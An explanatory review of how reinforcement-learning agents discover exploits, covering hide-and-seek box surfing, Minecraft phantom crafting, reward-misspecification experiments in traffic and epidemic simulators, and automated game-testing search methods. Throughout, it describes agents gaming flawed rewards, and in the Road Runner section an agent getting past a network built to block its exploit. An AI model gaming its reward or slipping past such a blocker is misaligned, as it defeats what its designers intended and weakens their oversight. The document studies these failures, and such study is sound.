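In Motif, a language model supplied the rewards that kept the agent alive long enough to find its exploit. An opposing team can play a similar role in hide-and-seek. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents against each other. After about 380 million games, one team learned to travel on top of boxes, which the researchers had not expected.

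The hiders try to stay out of sight, and the seekers try to see them. Each team has one to three agents. The arena contains three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps and some fixed walls, in a layout that changes from game to game. An agent can push itself along the floor, turn, grab a nearby object and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

A game lasts 240 steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96, and nobody earns anything during that time. On each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders gain 1 point if all of them are hidden and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite score. Apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, there are no other rewards, so an agent earns nothing just for moving a box or climbing a ramp.

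The agents again learned with PPO, an ordinary gradient-based method, without demonstrations or intrinsic reward. They explored through randomness in their actions. They trained by self-play, mostly against the current version of their own policy and occasionally against an older one.

### Running away and removing ramps

The earliest versions of the arena had no boundary. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders learned to grab a movable wall and run backwards with it until the game ended, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won this way. But Packt Hub, summarizing OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, says this happened only in rare cases. OpenAI's researchers put walls around the arena and added the penalty for leaving it.

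This exploit requires little exploration depth. Once the seekers can move, the hiders earn a point for every step they spend out of sight, so even a short run behind the wall brings some of the reward.

The hiders later found a flaw in how the simulator handles collisions. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the outer wall and the seekers could no longer use it. Packt Hub reports that the seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Both tricks depend more on precision than on a long sequence of actions.

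### Riding on a box

Box riding, which the researchers call "box surfing", takes more steps. It begins after the hiders have locked both ramps at the edge of the arena and shut themselves in a fort made of boxes and walls. A seeker then does the following:

1. It grabs a free box and drags it next to one of the locked ramps.
2. It climbs the ramp and jumps onto the box. The box is too high to climb from the floor, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.
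3. It grabs the box it is standing on.
4. It moves towards the fort, and the box moves with it.
5. It jumps into the fort.

A simulated agent can move a box while standing on it because the software applies a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground, and no opposite force acts on the box. Grabbing the box attaches it to the agent, so the force moves both of them. A person standing on a crate can't walk it across the floor, because each step forward pushes the crate backwards.

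Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the physics simulator, but OpenAI, whose explanation they quote, attributes it to how the agents propel themselves. The flaw therefore seems to lie in the agents' design, whereas pushing a ramp through a solid wall exploits how the simulator handles contact.

### How competition shortens the search

The table gives the approximate number of games before each strategy appeared. The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine and the others from Baker and colleagues.

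| Strategy | Team | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From early in training |
| Building forts | Hiders | 25 million |
| Using ramps to enter forts | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking ramps at the edge of the arena | Hiders | 110 million |
| Riding on boxes | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes first | Hiders | 458 million |

Each strategy makes the next one worth learning. While the hiders were out in the open, a seeker could earn points by chasing them and had little use for a ramp. Once the hiders had closed themselves in a fort, the seekers lost a point on every step. A seeker that got in with 50 steps left and kept the hiders in view would finish 100 points ahead of one that stayed outside. When the hiders locked the ramps away, the seekers were losing again, so any other way into the fort became as valuable as the ramps had been.

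By then, the seekers had most of the skills that box riding requires. They could drag ramps, climb them and jump into forts. The hiders had learned to drag boxes, which may have helped the seekers too, because all the agents share one network. The new steps were placing a box beside a ramp, getting onto the box and grabbing it from above, so the seekers had to find only that short sequence by chance.

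Even so, the hiders took only 10 million games to learn to lock the ramps away, while the seekers took another 270 million to start riding boxes, probably because box riding requires the longest stretch of actions without reward. The boxes' random starting positions may have shortened that stretch, since a box will sometimes already be near a locked ramp. Quanta Magazine also notes that a seeker on a box can see over walls, so it may start earning points before it reaches the fort.

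Competition doesn't help when partial progress isn't rewarded. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* with a version of rock-paper-scissors. The first player gets a reward only for winning n rounds in a row, and a loss or a draw ends the game. If both players choose at random, which is the best strategy for each, the first player wins one round in three and gets the reward once in 3^n games, or once in 59,049 games for ten rounds. When Chen and colleagues let the learner restart from later rounds, the number of samples it needed grew only in proportion to n.

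Restarts were also tried in a simpler version of hide-and-seek, in which the strategies go only as far as ramp defence. The agents went through all four stages with half as many samples as self-play needed, so competition alone evidently did not make the search as efficient as it could be.

### Batch size, search budget and capacity

A batch is the amount of experience the learner averages over each time it adjusts the network. Baker and colleagues normally used 64,000 short chunks of play, each ten steps long. At this size, a network of 1.6 million parameters reached the ramp defence after 132.3 million games, which took 34 hours. Halving the batch to 32,000 chunks made training take longer but hardly changed the number of games needed. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, the agents did not reach the ramp defence within the number of games OpenAI allowed.

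Batch size affects how noisy each adjustment is, but not the network's capacity or the number of games in the search budget. Suppose one chunk in 20,000 shows a seeker getting into a fort. A batch of 64,000 chunks will contain about three such successes on average, and only 4% of batches will contain none. With 8,000 chunks, about two-thirds of batches will contain none. The learner sees just as many successes overall with the smaller batches, but adjustments based on other events may undo what it learns from them. This explanation is plausible but untested, and smaller adjustments might have made the smaller batches work.

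The batch-size experiment stopped at the ramp defence, so it did not measure how batch size affects box riding. The main run gives better evidence about search budget. Baker and colleagues had expected the ramp defence to be the last stage, and if they had stopped there, they would not have discovered box riding. Box riding took 380 million games, more than three times as many as the ramp defence. At 240 steps per game, that is about 91 billion steps.

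Capacity seems to have had a modest effect. VentureBeat reports that increasing the network from 0.5 million to 5.8 million parameters made learning 2.2 times as efficient, so the larger network needed a little less than half as much experience. This doesn't suggest that the smaller network was incapable of learning the strategies.

Another experiment changed the learning signal but kept the policy network's capacity the same. During training, PPO uses a second network's predictions of future reward to estimate whether an action turned out better than expected. Baker and colleagues normally gave this network information about the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agent. When they limited it to what the agent could see, the agents learned to use ramps but did not learn the ramp defence within the same computing budget.

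### Agents rewarded for novelty

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the same kind of arena with an intrinsic reward in place of the hide-and-seek reward. In the simplest version, the program counts how often it has encountered each state and pays the agent

0.1 / √N,

where N is the count for the current state. To leave the agents something to explore, the researchers started all agents and objects in one quarter of the arena.

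The results depended heavily on what the state included. When it included only the boxes' positions, a single agent regularly moved boxes and learned to find its way around. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, the agent moved them less. With several agents and a state that included everything they could observe, box movement fell further. RND, the novelty reward that Küttler and colleagues tried in NetHack, did only slightly better there than counting states.

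Much of this is explained by the counting method, which divides each measurement into 30 ranges. The position of one box takes two measurements, so it has 900 possible values, and every further measurement multiplies the number of possible states by 30. With enough measurements, almost anything the agent does leads to a new state, so it gets no more reward for moving a box than for turning around. OpenAI describes these agents as moving objects in a seemingly undirected way, whereas the hide-and-seek agents built shelters.

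This is good evidence that competition directed exploration towards forts and ramps better than these novelty rewards did, but it is weak evidence about exploits. The novelty-driven agents had no opponents to find, so they would have gained no particular benefit from riding a box into a fort. Some of them could not have done so, because Baker and colleagues removed the ramps when training agents for four of their five later skill tests. The researchers also did not combine a novelty reward with competition, which might have led agents to discover box riding sooner than competition alone.

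### Other runs and other versions of the game

Baker and colleagues trained agents in the main arena with three random seeds. They report that behaviour changed in similar ways in every run, at nearly the same times early in training and at more varied times later. This looks more reliable than the Q\*bert scoring bug, which the canonical evolution strategy found in one run out of three. But even if all three runs led to box riding, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 29% to 100%.

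The result also depends on details of the arena. Baker and colleagues found that the agents needed far more experience if, for example, each agent had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team. Box riding became worthwhile because the hiders could lock ramps but had not yet learned to lock every box. Even after they learned this, teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes, which left the seekers one to ride.

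Competition led to another exploit when Baker and colleagues changed the rules so that seekers earned points by collecting food from the middle of the arena and hiders lost the same number of points. After about 70 billion steps of training, the hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, and trap them there with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. The hiders were penalized for standing near the outer walls after the preparation phase. Removing this penalty halved the training time, and applying it throughout the game doubled the training time. When the penalty applied throughout, the hiders stayed away from the walls and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner.

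Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, reproduced chasing and fort building, but with agents that could fly. The experiment had no ramps, so it could not test box riding. Kamal and colleagues rewarded the hiders directly for closing doors and windows, and trained them on four levels of increasing difficulty. After 3.3 million steps without the levels, the hiders had learned only to run away. Kamal and colleagues say that their hiders built shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million for Baker and colleagues. This comparison is mistaken because the 25 million are whole games, which amount to 6 billion steps.

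Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of games needed. In *AgentGarten* (2026), a pretrained model played a similar game with one hider and one seeker, controlling each with short computer programs. After every round of five games, it wrote notes for the next round. The hider built a shelter by round 4 and the seeker used a ramp by round 10, so these took at most 20 and 50 games, compared with 25 million and 100 million for the earlier agents. *AgentGarten* warns against treating this as a direct measure of efficiency, because the model already knew about objects, tools and geometry, while the earlier agents started from nothing. Box riding would be a harder test because ordinary boxes don't work that way, although a model trained on internet text may already have read about it.

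## Exploits that ordinary exploration finds in Minecraft and a traffic simulator

The seekers in hide-and-seek began riding boxes only after 380 million games. An agent can reach some other exploits in a few actions, or by exaggerating something it already does, so how deeply it explores is unlikely to explain whether it uses them. In Minecraft, one such exploit apparently stopped an agent from learning a much longer task. In a traffic simulator, only large networks exploited a badly chosen reward, which is better evidence for the role of capacity than any of the Atari or NetHack cases.

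### Phantom crafting

Minecraft players gather materials and make them into tools, and most tools require simpler ones. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world. The agents see the same screen as a human player and operate a mouse and keyboard 20 times a second. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes to make the pickaxe, or 24,000 actions at that rate.

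At that speed, getting one log from a tree, the first step, takes 60 attack actions in a row. Blind search is very unlikely to complete it. A policy that attacks half the time would succeed about once in 2^60 attempts, or roughly 10^18, and training lasted only 16.8 billion frames. An agent that started from random parameters got almost no reward.

Baker and colleagues therefore supplied prior knowledge. They collected about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos, used a separate network to estimate the players' key presses and mouse movements, and trained a policy, which they call the foundation model, to imitate those actions. They then trained it further with gradient-based reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each item on the way to the pickaxe.

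| Items | Points available |
|---|---|
| Logs, planks and sticks | 3 |
| Crafting table | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe and furnace | 4 |
| Coal and torches | 4 |
| Iron ore, iron ingots and iron pickaxe | 12 |
| Diamonds | 8/3 each, without limit |
| Diamond pickaxes | 8 each, without limit |

The exploit uses a glitch in the recipe book, a menu where players choose items to make. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent could click an item in the book and close the inventory before the crafting grid filled. The item then appeared in the inventory, although the agent had not made it or used any materials. The item was useless, and the game did not record it as crafted, but the reward function counted it as obtained.

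The exploit takes a few actions, whereas the Q\*bert scoring bug appears only after the agent has cleared a pyramid. But it is probably that short only for an agent that already uses the crafting menus, as the foundation model had learned to do from the videos. The agent that started from random parameters cannot have used the glitch much, or it would have earned more reward. So the prior knowledge that let the pretrained agent collect logs probably also let it find the exploit.

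### How the shortcut blocked the longer task

A crafting table is a block that players place on the ground and use to make larger items, including pickaxes. A phantom table earns the same point as a real one, but the agent cannot use it to make a wooden pickaxe. Without a pickaxe, the agent cannot mine the stone it needs to make the next tools.

The point for the table was meant to guide the agent along this route. Suppose a real table can lead to later rewards worth V, and the agent has a probability q of earning them. Without the glitch, making a real table is worth 1 + qV. The agent can earn the point for only one table, so if a phantom has already earned it, a real table is worth qV. The items from the wooden pickaxe to the iron pickaxe, leaving out coal and torches, are worth 16 points, so V = 16. If a beginner's q is 0.01, the value of making a real table falls by 86%, from 1.16 to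 0.16.

Delay weakens the incentive further. The training procedure discounts later rewards by 0.1% per frame, so a point received 50 seconds from now counts 37% as much as an immediate one. Skilled players take about that long to make their first table, while a phantom takes a moment.

Skills that earn no reward also tend to disappear during training. Baker and colleagues normally added a penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour. When they removed it, one agent learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which it could already get before reinforcement learning began. They think it forgot the later skills before those skills had earned any reward. An agent that gets its points from phantom tables could forget how to make real ones in the same way.

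The reward has a similar trap that involves no bug. Once the agent has made a wooden pickaxe, it can collect cobblestone fastest by digging straight down and leaving the crafting table behind. But it needs a table again to make the stone pickaxe, so the fastest route to the cobblestone reward makes the next reward harder to reach.

The two accounts of the failed agent differ on how far it got and why it failed. Dharna and colleagues report that it could not learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe, and that the researchers thought phantom crafting was the main reason. In the 2022 paper, Baker and colleagues report that the agent trained directly from the foundation model learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces but could not smelt the ore into ingots. They attributed this to the foundation model being too unlikely to smelt iron, even with the right materials.

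Iron ore has no crafting recipe, and mining it takes at least a stone pickaxe, so an agent that collected ore must have made real tables and pickaxes at least sometimes. The later account may describe an earlier run, or may refer to the iron pickaxe, which does require smelting. A phantom furnace would also fit the 2022 result, since the agent would receive the point for a furnace but have nothing to smelt with. Researchers could test this by comparing the furnaces in the agent's inventory with the game's count of furnaces made, because the game does not record phantom items as crafted.

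### Why better-prepared agents avoided it

Phantom crafting did not occur when the researchers started from their "early-game model", which they made by giving the foundation model extra imitation training on videos with descriptions such as "new world" or "let's play episode 1". The early-game model was therefore also trained on all of the foundation model's data, although Dharna and colleagues describe it as trained only on the first few minutes of play. Before any reinforcement learning, it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model and 6.1 times as many planks.

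In the formula, this extra practice raises q. The early-game model was more likely to make a real table, and probably more likely to use it, so training had more successes to reinforce. The researchers hypothesized much the same thing. After reinforcement learning, this agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players given the same goal reached these milestones in 57%, 15% and 12% of games, respectively.

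When q is 0.8, a real table is worth 13.8 points without the glitch and 12.8 with it, a loss of only 7%. An agent that can already finish most of the task therefore has good reason to keep making real tables, because if it relies on a phantom table, it gives up about 13 points of expected reward to get one point slightly sooner. Dharna and colleagues suggest that a skilled agent that rediscovers the loophole will abandon it for this reason.

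This reasoning depends on which items the agent can fake. The reward for diamond pickaxes had no limit, so an agent that could fake them would have an incentive to keep doing so, however skilled it was. The agents' average rewards levelled off near 13 and 25, so none of them can have been faking pickaxes regularly.

The two agents had the same network of about 248 million parameters, the same training method and the same search budget, so capacity and budget cannot explain the difference between them. That leaves prior knowledge and luck, which is a real possibility because Baker and colleagues trained each agent only once. A larger network would not necessarily have started with better crafting habits. Among foundation models of three sizes, the smallest, with 71 million parameters, played best without further training. The largest did best only after extra imitation training on recordings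 of people building houses.

### Nine flawed rewards

In Minecraft, the more skilled agent avoided the exploit. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, often found the opposite. They trained agents on a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the designer wants, and then measured the true reward separately. They used four simulators:

- In the traffic simulator, the agent controls the acceleration of a few cars among others that follow a model of human driving.
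- In the epidemic simulator, it raises, lowers or maintains social distancing rules in a population modelled on Austin, Texas.
- In the diabetes simulator, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane along a river.

The table lists the nine proxies, and whether larger networks scored lower on the true reward.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy reward | Lower true reward | Sudden shift |
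|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health costs count too little | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political costs left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | No | No |
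| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of the networks, which changed the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. In five of the nine cases, the larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

They also varied three other things, each in one simulator. On Riverraid, they trained for longer with the proxy that undervalued smooth movement. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but then the true reward fell. Larger networks had not caused such a fall with this proxy, so the bigger search budget caused harm that extra capacity had not.

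The traffic simulator rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. A smaller step, which gives the agent finer control, lowered the true reward but hardly changed the proxy reward. In the epidemic simulator, testing more of the population at random reduced the noise in the agent's observations. The true reward fell slightly, and the proxy reward again stayed about the same. These agents became worse at the real task without becoming better at the proxy, so the two experiments provide little evidence about skill at exploiting a reward. Several solutions probably earned about the same proxy reward, and the extra precision or information changed which one the agent settled on.

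### The car that never merges

The clearest effect of capacity appeared on a simulated motorway with a slip road. The agent was meant to keep commuting times short, but its proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the motorway traffic. Large networks stopped their own cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the motorway traffic flowed freely, but the people in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

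An invented example shows how the proxy goes wrong. Twenty cars have to travel one kilometre, and one of them starts on the slip road. If it merges, everyone drives at 25 metres per second and arrives in 40 seconds. If it stops, the other nineteen drive at 30 metres per second and arrive in 33 seconds. The average speed rises from 25 to 28.5. But if the stopped car waits ten minutes, the average journey takes 62 seconds instead of 40. In general, stopping one of n cars raises the average speed when

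(n − 1)Δ > v,

where v is the speed at which everyone drives if it merges and Δ is how much faster the others can go if it doesn't. A stopped car can pull the average speed down only by its own share, but there is no limit to how much time it can add.

One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward, leaving out ambiguous cases. Of the 23 remaining policies on this task, 7 were problematic. Pan and colleagues used a network with a single hidden layer of four units as their reference for acceptable behaviour.

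This is the strongest evidence so far that capacity matters, because the researchers varied the size of the network and behaviour changed with it. But it doesn't show that the small networks were unable to represent the exploit. A policy that always brakes is simpler than one that merges, because it gives the same output whatever the car observes, and a network needs no hidden units for that. Unless the car has to stop at a particular moment to earn the higher reward, four units should be more than enough.

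The larger networks may instead have been easier to train. Pan and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, using a second network to predict future reward, and they always made this network the same size as the policy network. When a car brakes, the average speed drops immediately, but the benefit to other cars comes later. A larger second network may have predicted that benefit better and so helped the agent learn that braking was worthwhile. The second network also made a difference in hide-and-seek. Enlarging only one of the two networks in the traffic simulator would separate these explanations.

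The choice of proxy also matters. Most of the proxy rewards correlated strongly with the true rewards, even when agents went on to exploit the difference. Only average speed on the merging road correlated negatively with the true reward. So the most striking example of harm from large networks comes from a proxy that was already a poor guide to the goal.

### Sudden shifts in behaviour

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions, and warn that they would be hard to predict from results on smaller networks.

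The true reward can drop sharply even if ability improves smoothly. Suppose that merging and stopping each earn a proxy reward that rises smoothly with network size, and that the reward for stopping rises faster. A learner that always finds the option with the higher proxy reward will switch from merging to stopping at the network size where the two proxy rewards are equal. The proxy reward will hardly change at that point, but the true reward will fall abruptly from the level for merging to the level for stopping.

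However, Pan and colleagues report that the proxy reward also rose rapidly at the threshold, which a simple crossover between two equally good policies would not cause. The rise suggests that the higher-reward policy was already available at slightly smaller network sizes, but those networks either failed to find it or could not carry it out well enough.

In the merging task, small changes towards stopping may lower the average speed, even though stopping completely raises it. A car that brakes halfway and then joins the motorway slowly will hold up the traffic behind it. A learner that improves by small steps would therefore tend to keep merging unless something moved it past these intermediate policies. This explanation is untested, but a simple check would be to restart small networks from a policy that already stops. If they kept stopping, the difficulty would have been finding the exploit,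 whereas a return to merging would mean they probably could not benefit from it.

### New actions or better timing

The larger networks rarely did anything the smaller ones could not. Every traffic policy could brake, and the large ones braked until the car stopped. In the epidemic simulator, all the networks had the same three actions, but the large ones tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The proxy left out the political damage from imposing rules before the public could see any reason for them.

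In the diabetes simulator, the larger networks gave more insulin, which reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but made the treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks must have used more than that for each visit they prevented. The true reward fell gradually, as one would expect if the agent was doing more of the same thing.

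Pan and colleagues also built detectors that compare each policy's choices with those of a trusted smaller network, and their results suggest the same thing. In the epidemic simulator, the average difference was little or no better than chance at identifying the problematic policies, but the range between the smallest and largest differences ranked a problematic policy above an acceptable one 88% of the time. This would make sense if the problematic policies made mostly similar choices and differed greatly at a few moments. The evidence is weak, though, because the test covered only 13 policies, 6 of them problematic.

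The study also found one actual software bug, in Riverraid, where Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a way to halt the plane at the beginning of the level while the simulator kept running, so they survived without going anywhere. Pan and colleagues do not report that larger networks found this bug more often. With the same reward, larger networks generally flew better and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the true reward.

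The experiments therefore support the claim that a larger network will often gain more from a flawed reward when the exploit is made of familiar actions. They don't show that larger networks are better at discovering long or unusual action sequences, because none of the exploits tied to network size required one.

### Dying to repeat an easy level

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player is a bird that scores points by eating seed and knocking out a coyote that chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that ordinary reinforcement learning was already known to find. The agent lets itself die at a precise time on the first level, which makes it repeat part of that level. It scores more points there than it would on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

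Random play includes many deaths, so a learner will sooner or later die at a moment when dying increases its reward. Blocking one version of the exploit may not prevent others. Saunders and colleagues trained a second network to recognize and block moves that would lead to a death on the first level. An early version worked at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocking network presumably failed to recognize this death because it looked different from its training examples.

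Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the score, but a very different policy would raise it. An agent that had mastered the second level would have little reason to repeat the first. Phantom crafting is similar, at least for items other than diamond pickaxes, because the intended task gives far more reward once the agent can do it.

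Greater skill doesn't stop an agent from using an exploit that gives more reward than the intended task. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Dharna and colleagues also describe, an agent circles in a lagoon and repeatedly hits three targets that keep reappearing. It scores about 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could by finishing the course normally, so a better driver would have no reason to leave the lagoon. Stopping on the slip road is probably the same kind of exploit, because blocking the merge raises the average speed no matter how well the car can merge. This may be why greater ability worsened the problem in the traffic simulator but reduced it in Minecraft.

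## Game testing programs measured on known bugs

Nobody knows how many flaws Q\*bert or the hide-and-seek simulator contains beyond the exploits already described, so nobody can say what share of the flaws a search missed. Research on game testing offers better evidence because researchers can count the bugs each program misses as well as those it finds. To do this, they plant bugs in a game or list the bugs that several testing programs found. They can also repeat each search, which helps distinguish a reliable method from a lucky run.

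Most of these bugs don't raise a score, so they aren't exploits. Finding them is a similar search problem, though, because the program has to bring the game into an unusual state, sometimes after a long stretch of ordinary play. The main weakness of the evidence is that people can plant only the bugs they think of, which are probably simpler than the Q\*bert scoring bug.

### Rewarding an agent for finding slow spots

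Games slow down when they have too much to draw. In *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games*, Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues (2022) trained agents to find where this happens. Their method, RELINE, adds a bonus for each slow spot to the usual reward for playing well. They compared it with random play and with an agent trained without the bonus.

The researchers began with two simple games. In CartPole, the player slides a cart left and right to keep a pole upright, and in MsPacman, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They chose two narrow zones in CartPole, one on each side of the start, and four gateways in the maze, and counted a bug as found whenever the agent entered one of these places. RELINE earned 50 points for its first visit to each place in an episode, whereas a dot in MsPacman was worth 1. Both learners trained for the same number of episodes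 and differed only in their reward. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind and had each one play 1,000 test episodes. The table gives the average number of those episodes in which the agent found the bugs.

| Bugs found in a single episode | Random play | Ordinary learner | RELINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, at least one of two | 12 | 715 | 965 |
| CartPole, both | 0 | 5 | 102 |
| MsPacman, at least one of four | 24 | 700 | 971 |
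| MsPacman, at least two | 17 | 356 | 966 |
| MsPacman, at least three | 1 | 114 | 914 |
| MsPacman, all four | 1 | 25 | 879 |

The ordinary learner did much better than random play because it survived longer. RELINE's further advantage is harder to interpret because its training rewarded it for finding the same bugs that the test counted. The result shows that a learner will reliably return to places where it has been rewarded, but not that it would find a bug its training didn't reward.

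The table also makes random play look worse than it was. A tester needs to see each bug only once, and can collect bugs from different episodes. In CartPole, random play found a bug in about 12 of 1,000 episodes. If the cart is equally likely to drift either way, the chance that all 12 bugs were on the same side is 1 in 2,048. Random play therefore almost certainly found both bugs, though never in the same episode. In MsPacman, it typically found all four bugs in one of every 1,000 episodes.

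The agent's skill still limited what the bonus could achieve. To find both CartPole bugs in one episode, an agent has to move the cart far to one side and then far to the other without dropping the pole, which Tufano and colleagues say is difficult even for a person. RELINE agents did this in an average of 102 episodes each, but the median was 47, so a few of the ten agents did much better than the rest.

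In the racing game SuperTuxKart, the researchers looked for real slow spots instead of planting them. They counted a spot as slow if the game took more than 18.36 milliseconds to draw four frames on most visits. That threshold is about 218 frames per second, so a player on their powerful machine would not notice most of these spots. In 1,000 episodes, RELINE found 173 slow spots, random play found 90 and the ordinary learner found 33.

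The ordinary learner found fewer slow points than random play because it drove around the track and had no incentive to explore elsewhere. The random agent wandered near the starting line, often far off the track, and found 90 slow points, at least 69 of which neither learner found. It visited each one 829 times on average, so more episodes would have covered the same ground.

Nobody knows how many slow points the track has, but the overlap between the two learners gives a rough idea. They had 14 points in common. If each had found its points independently, the total would be about

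173 × 33 / 14 ≈ 408,

and RELINE would have missed more than half. The true number is probably higher, because both learners had reason to stay near the track and so would tend to find the same points.

### Tree search with more time or more memory

Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer (2020), in *Enhancing the Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for Video Game Testing*, varied the computing time directly. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many short futures before each move and records the results in a branching tree. It repeatedly follows the option with the highest value of

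X̄ᵢ + 2C·√(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where X̄ᵢ is the average score of option i so far, nᵢ is how often the search has tried it, n is the number of tries for all options together, and C controls how much the search explores. The second term is large for options that it has rarely tried.

The researchers built three small puzzle games with four levels each and planted 45 bugs, mostly by changing the rules. In one level, for example, the player can walk through a wall and finish without the key. An automatic checker examined each sequence of moves for bugs. Fifteen people also tested the games, producing 427 recordings.

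The search had either 40 or 300 milliseconds per move. Plain search discarded its tree after every move, while another version reused it. When that version reached a position that was in the old tree, it started from the position's old average score, counted as a single visit. Both versions used goals that the researchers had extracted from the human recordings. The table shows the share of planted bugs each version found, as 95% confidence intervals.

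| Game | Plain, 40 ms | Reuse, 40 ms | Plain, 300 ms | Reuse, 300 ms | Individual human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (6 × 7 squares) | 86–100% | 92–100% | 100% | 94–100% | 43–56% |
| B (8 × 9 squares) | 67–73% | 77–87% | 76–84% | 77–82% | 30–46% |
| C (10 × 11 squares) | 60–68% | 72–80% | 68–90% | 76–94% | 27–44% |

In the two larger games, remembering earlier positions helped about as much as multiplying the computing time by 7.5. But with 300 milliseconds of computing time, it made no clear difference. Ariyurek and colleagues suggest that in small games, remembering positions makes the search less random. A search that already has time to examine most nearby possibilities gains little from remembering them, and loses some of the variety that leads it to unusual ones.

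The researchers also tried three other changes to the search, and none was consistently the best. One favoured options whose results varied widely. It did best overall with the goals from human recordings, but was among the least successful with goals they had made by altering the intended route through a level.

The choice of goal mattered more than time or memory. When plain search followed the intended route through Game C, it found 10% of the bugs with 40 milliseconds per move and 10–16% with 300. With goals from human recordings, it found 60–68% with the same 40 milliseconds per move. These goals included habits such as pushing against walls, but they did not reveal where the bugs were, because they came from the other three levels of the same game. The comparison with individual people is still less impressive, since the program had learned from people what to try.

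Together, the human testers found 90% of the bugs in Games A and C and all of those in Game B. If all fifteen tested Game C and each had an independent 35% chance of finding any given bug, they would have missed only about 0.2% of its bugs between them. They actually missed 10%, so some bugs were probably hard for everyone, and more testers with the same habits might not have found them.

### Returning to places already reached

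In a large game world, even reaching a bug takes a long time. Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022), in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, used Go-Explore, the search that returned to saved positions in Montezuma's Revenge, to look for places that players should not be able to reach. They tested it on three levels:

- a small one of about 100 by 100 metres, with two planted bugs
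- a city of about 1.5 by 1.5 kilometres
- a level with several storeys and difficult terrain, which was no larger than the city

The search keeps a list of positions at least one metre apart. After every 128 steps, each agent jumps to a saved position and takes random actions from there. In one version, the chance of choosing a position is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of earlier visits. In another, it is proportional to 1/d, where d is the distance to the nearest unreached point on the navigation mesh, the map of walkable surfaces that computer-controlled characters use. A third version combines the two. The program flags any position more than three metres from the mesh as a possible bug.

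The baselines were RND, the novelty reward that also failed on the Oracle task in NetHack, and random actions without saved positions. Every method ran for 200,000 steps on the small level and 10 million on each of the others, with four random seeds. On the larger levels, the baselines made little progress, while Go-Explore covered the city's walkable area within ten hours on one machine.

Go-Explore consistently found both planted bugs. One was a badly configured wall that agents could climb onto and then fall off the map, and the other was a block that should have been solid but that agents could enter. Go-Explore also got outside the city's intended boundaries in several places. On the third level, it climbed large structures and fell from them into areas players were not meant to reach. Two planted bugs are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, since a search that finds half of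 all such bugs would find both a quarter of the time. Nobody had catalogued the bugs in the larger levels, so we don't know how many it missed there.

Further tests on the city level separated the effect of saved positions from that of the exploration method. Agents that took random actions did much better when they restarted from randomly chosen saved positions than when they always restarted from the beginning. An agent that always returns to the start after 128 steps can never see anything more than 128 steps away, however many attempts it makes. Favouring promising saved positions improved the results further. With the same saved positions, agents trained with RND were ahead at first but eventually fell behind those taking random actions.

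Recording positions in more detail sometimes slowed the search. On the small level, the search based on visit counts reached every target point after 119,000 steps when it saved positions one metre apart, and after 90,000 when they were five metres apart. Lu and colleagues still expect the finer spacing to help on harder levels. On the city level, heading for unreached parts of the mesh covered the walkable area fastest but discovered far fewer distinct positions than the versions that used visit counts. That probably makes it less useful for finding bugs, because the places that players should not reach are mostly off the mesh.

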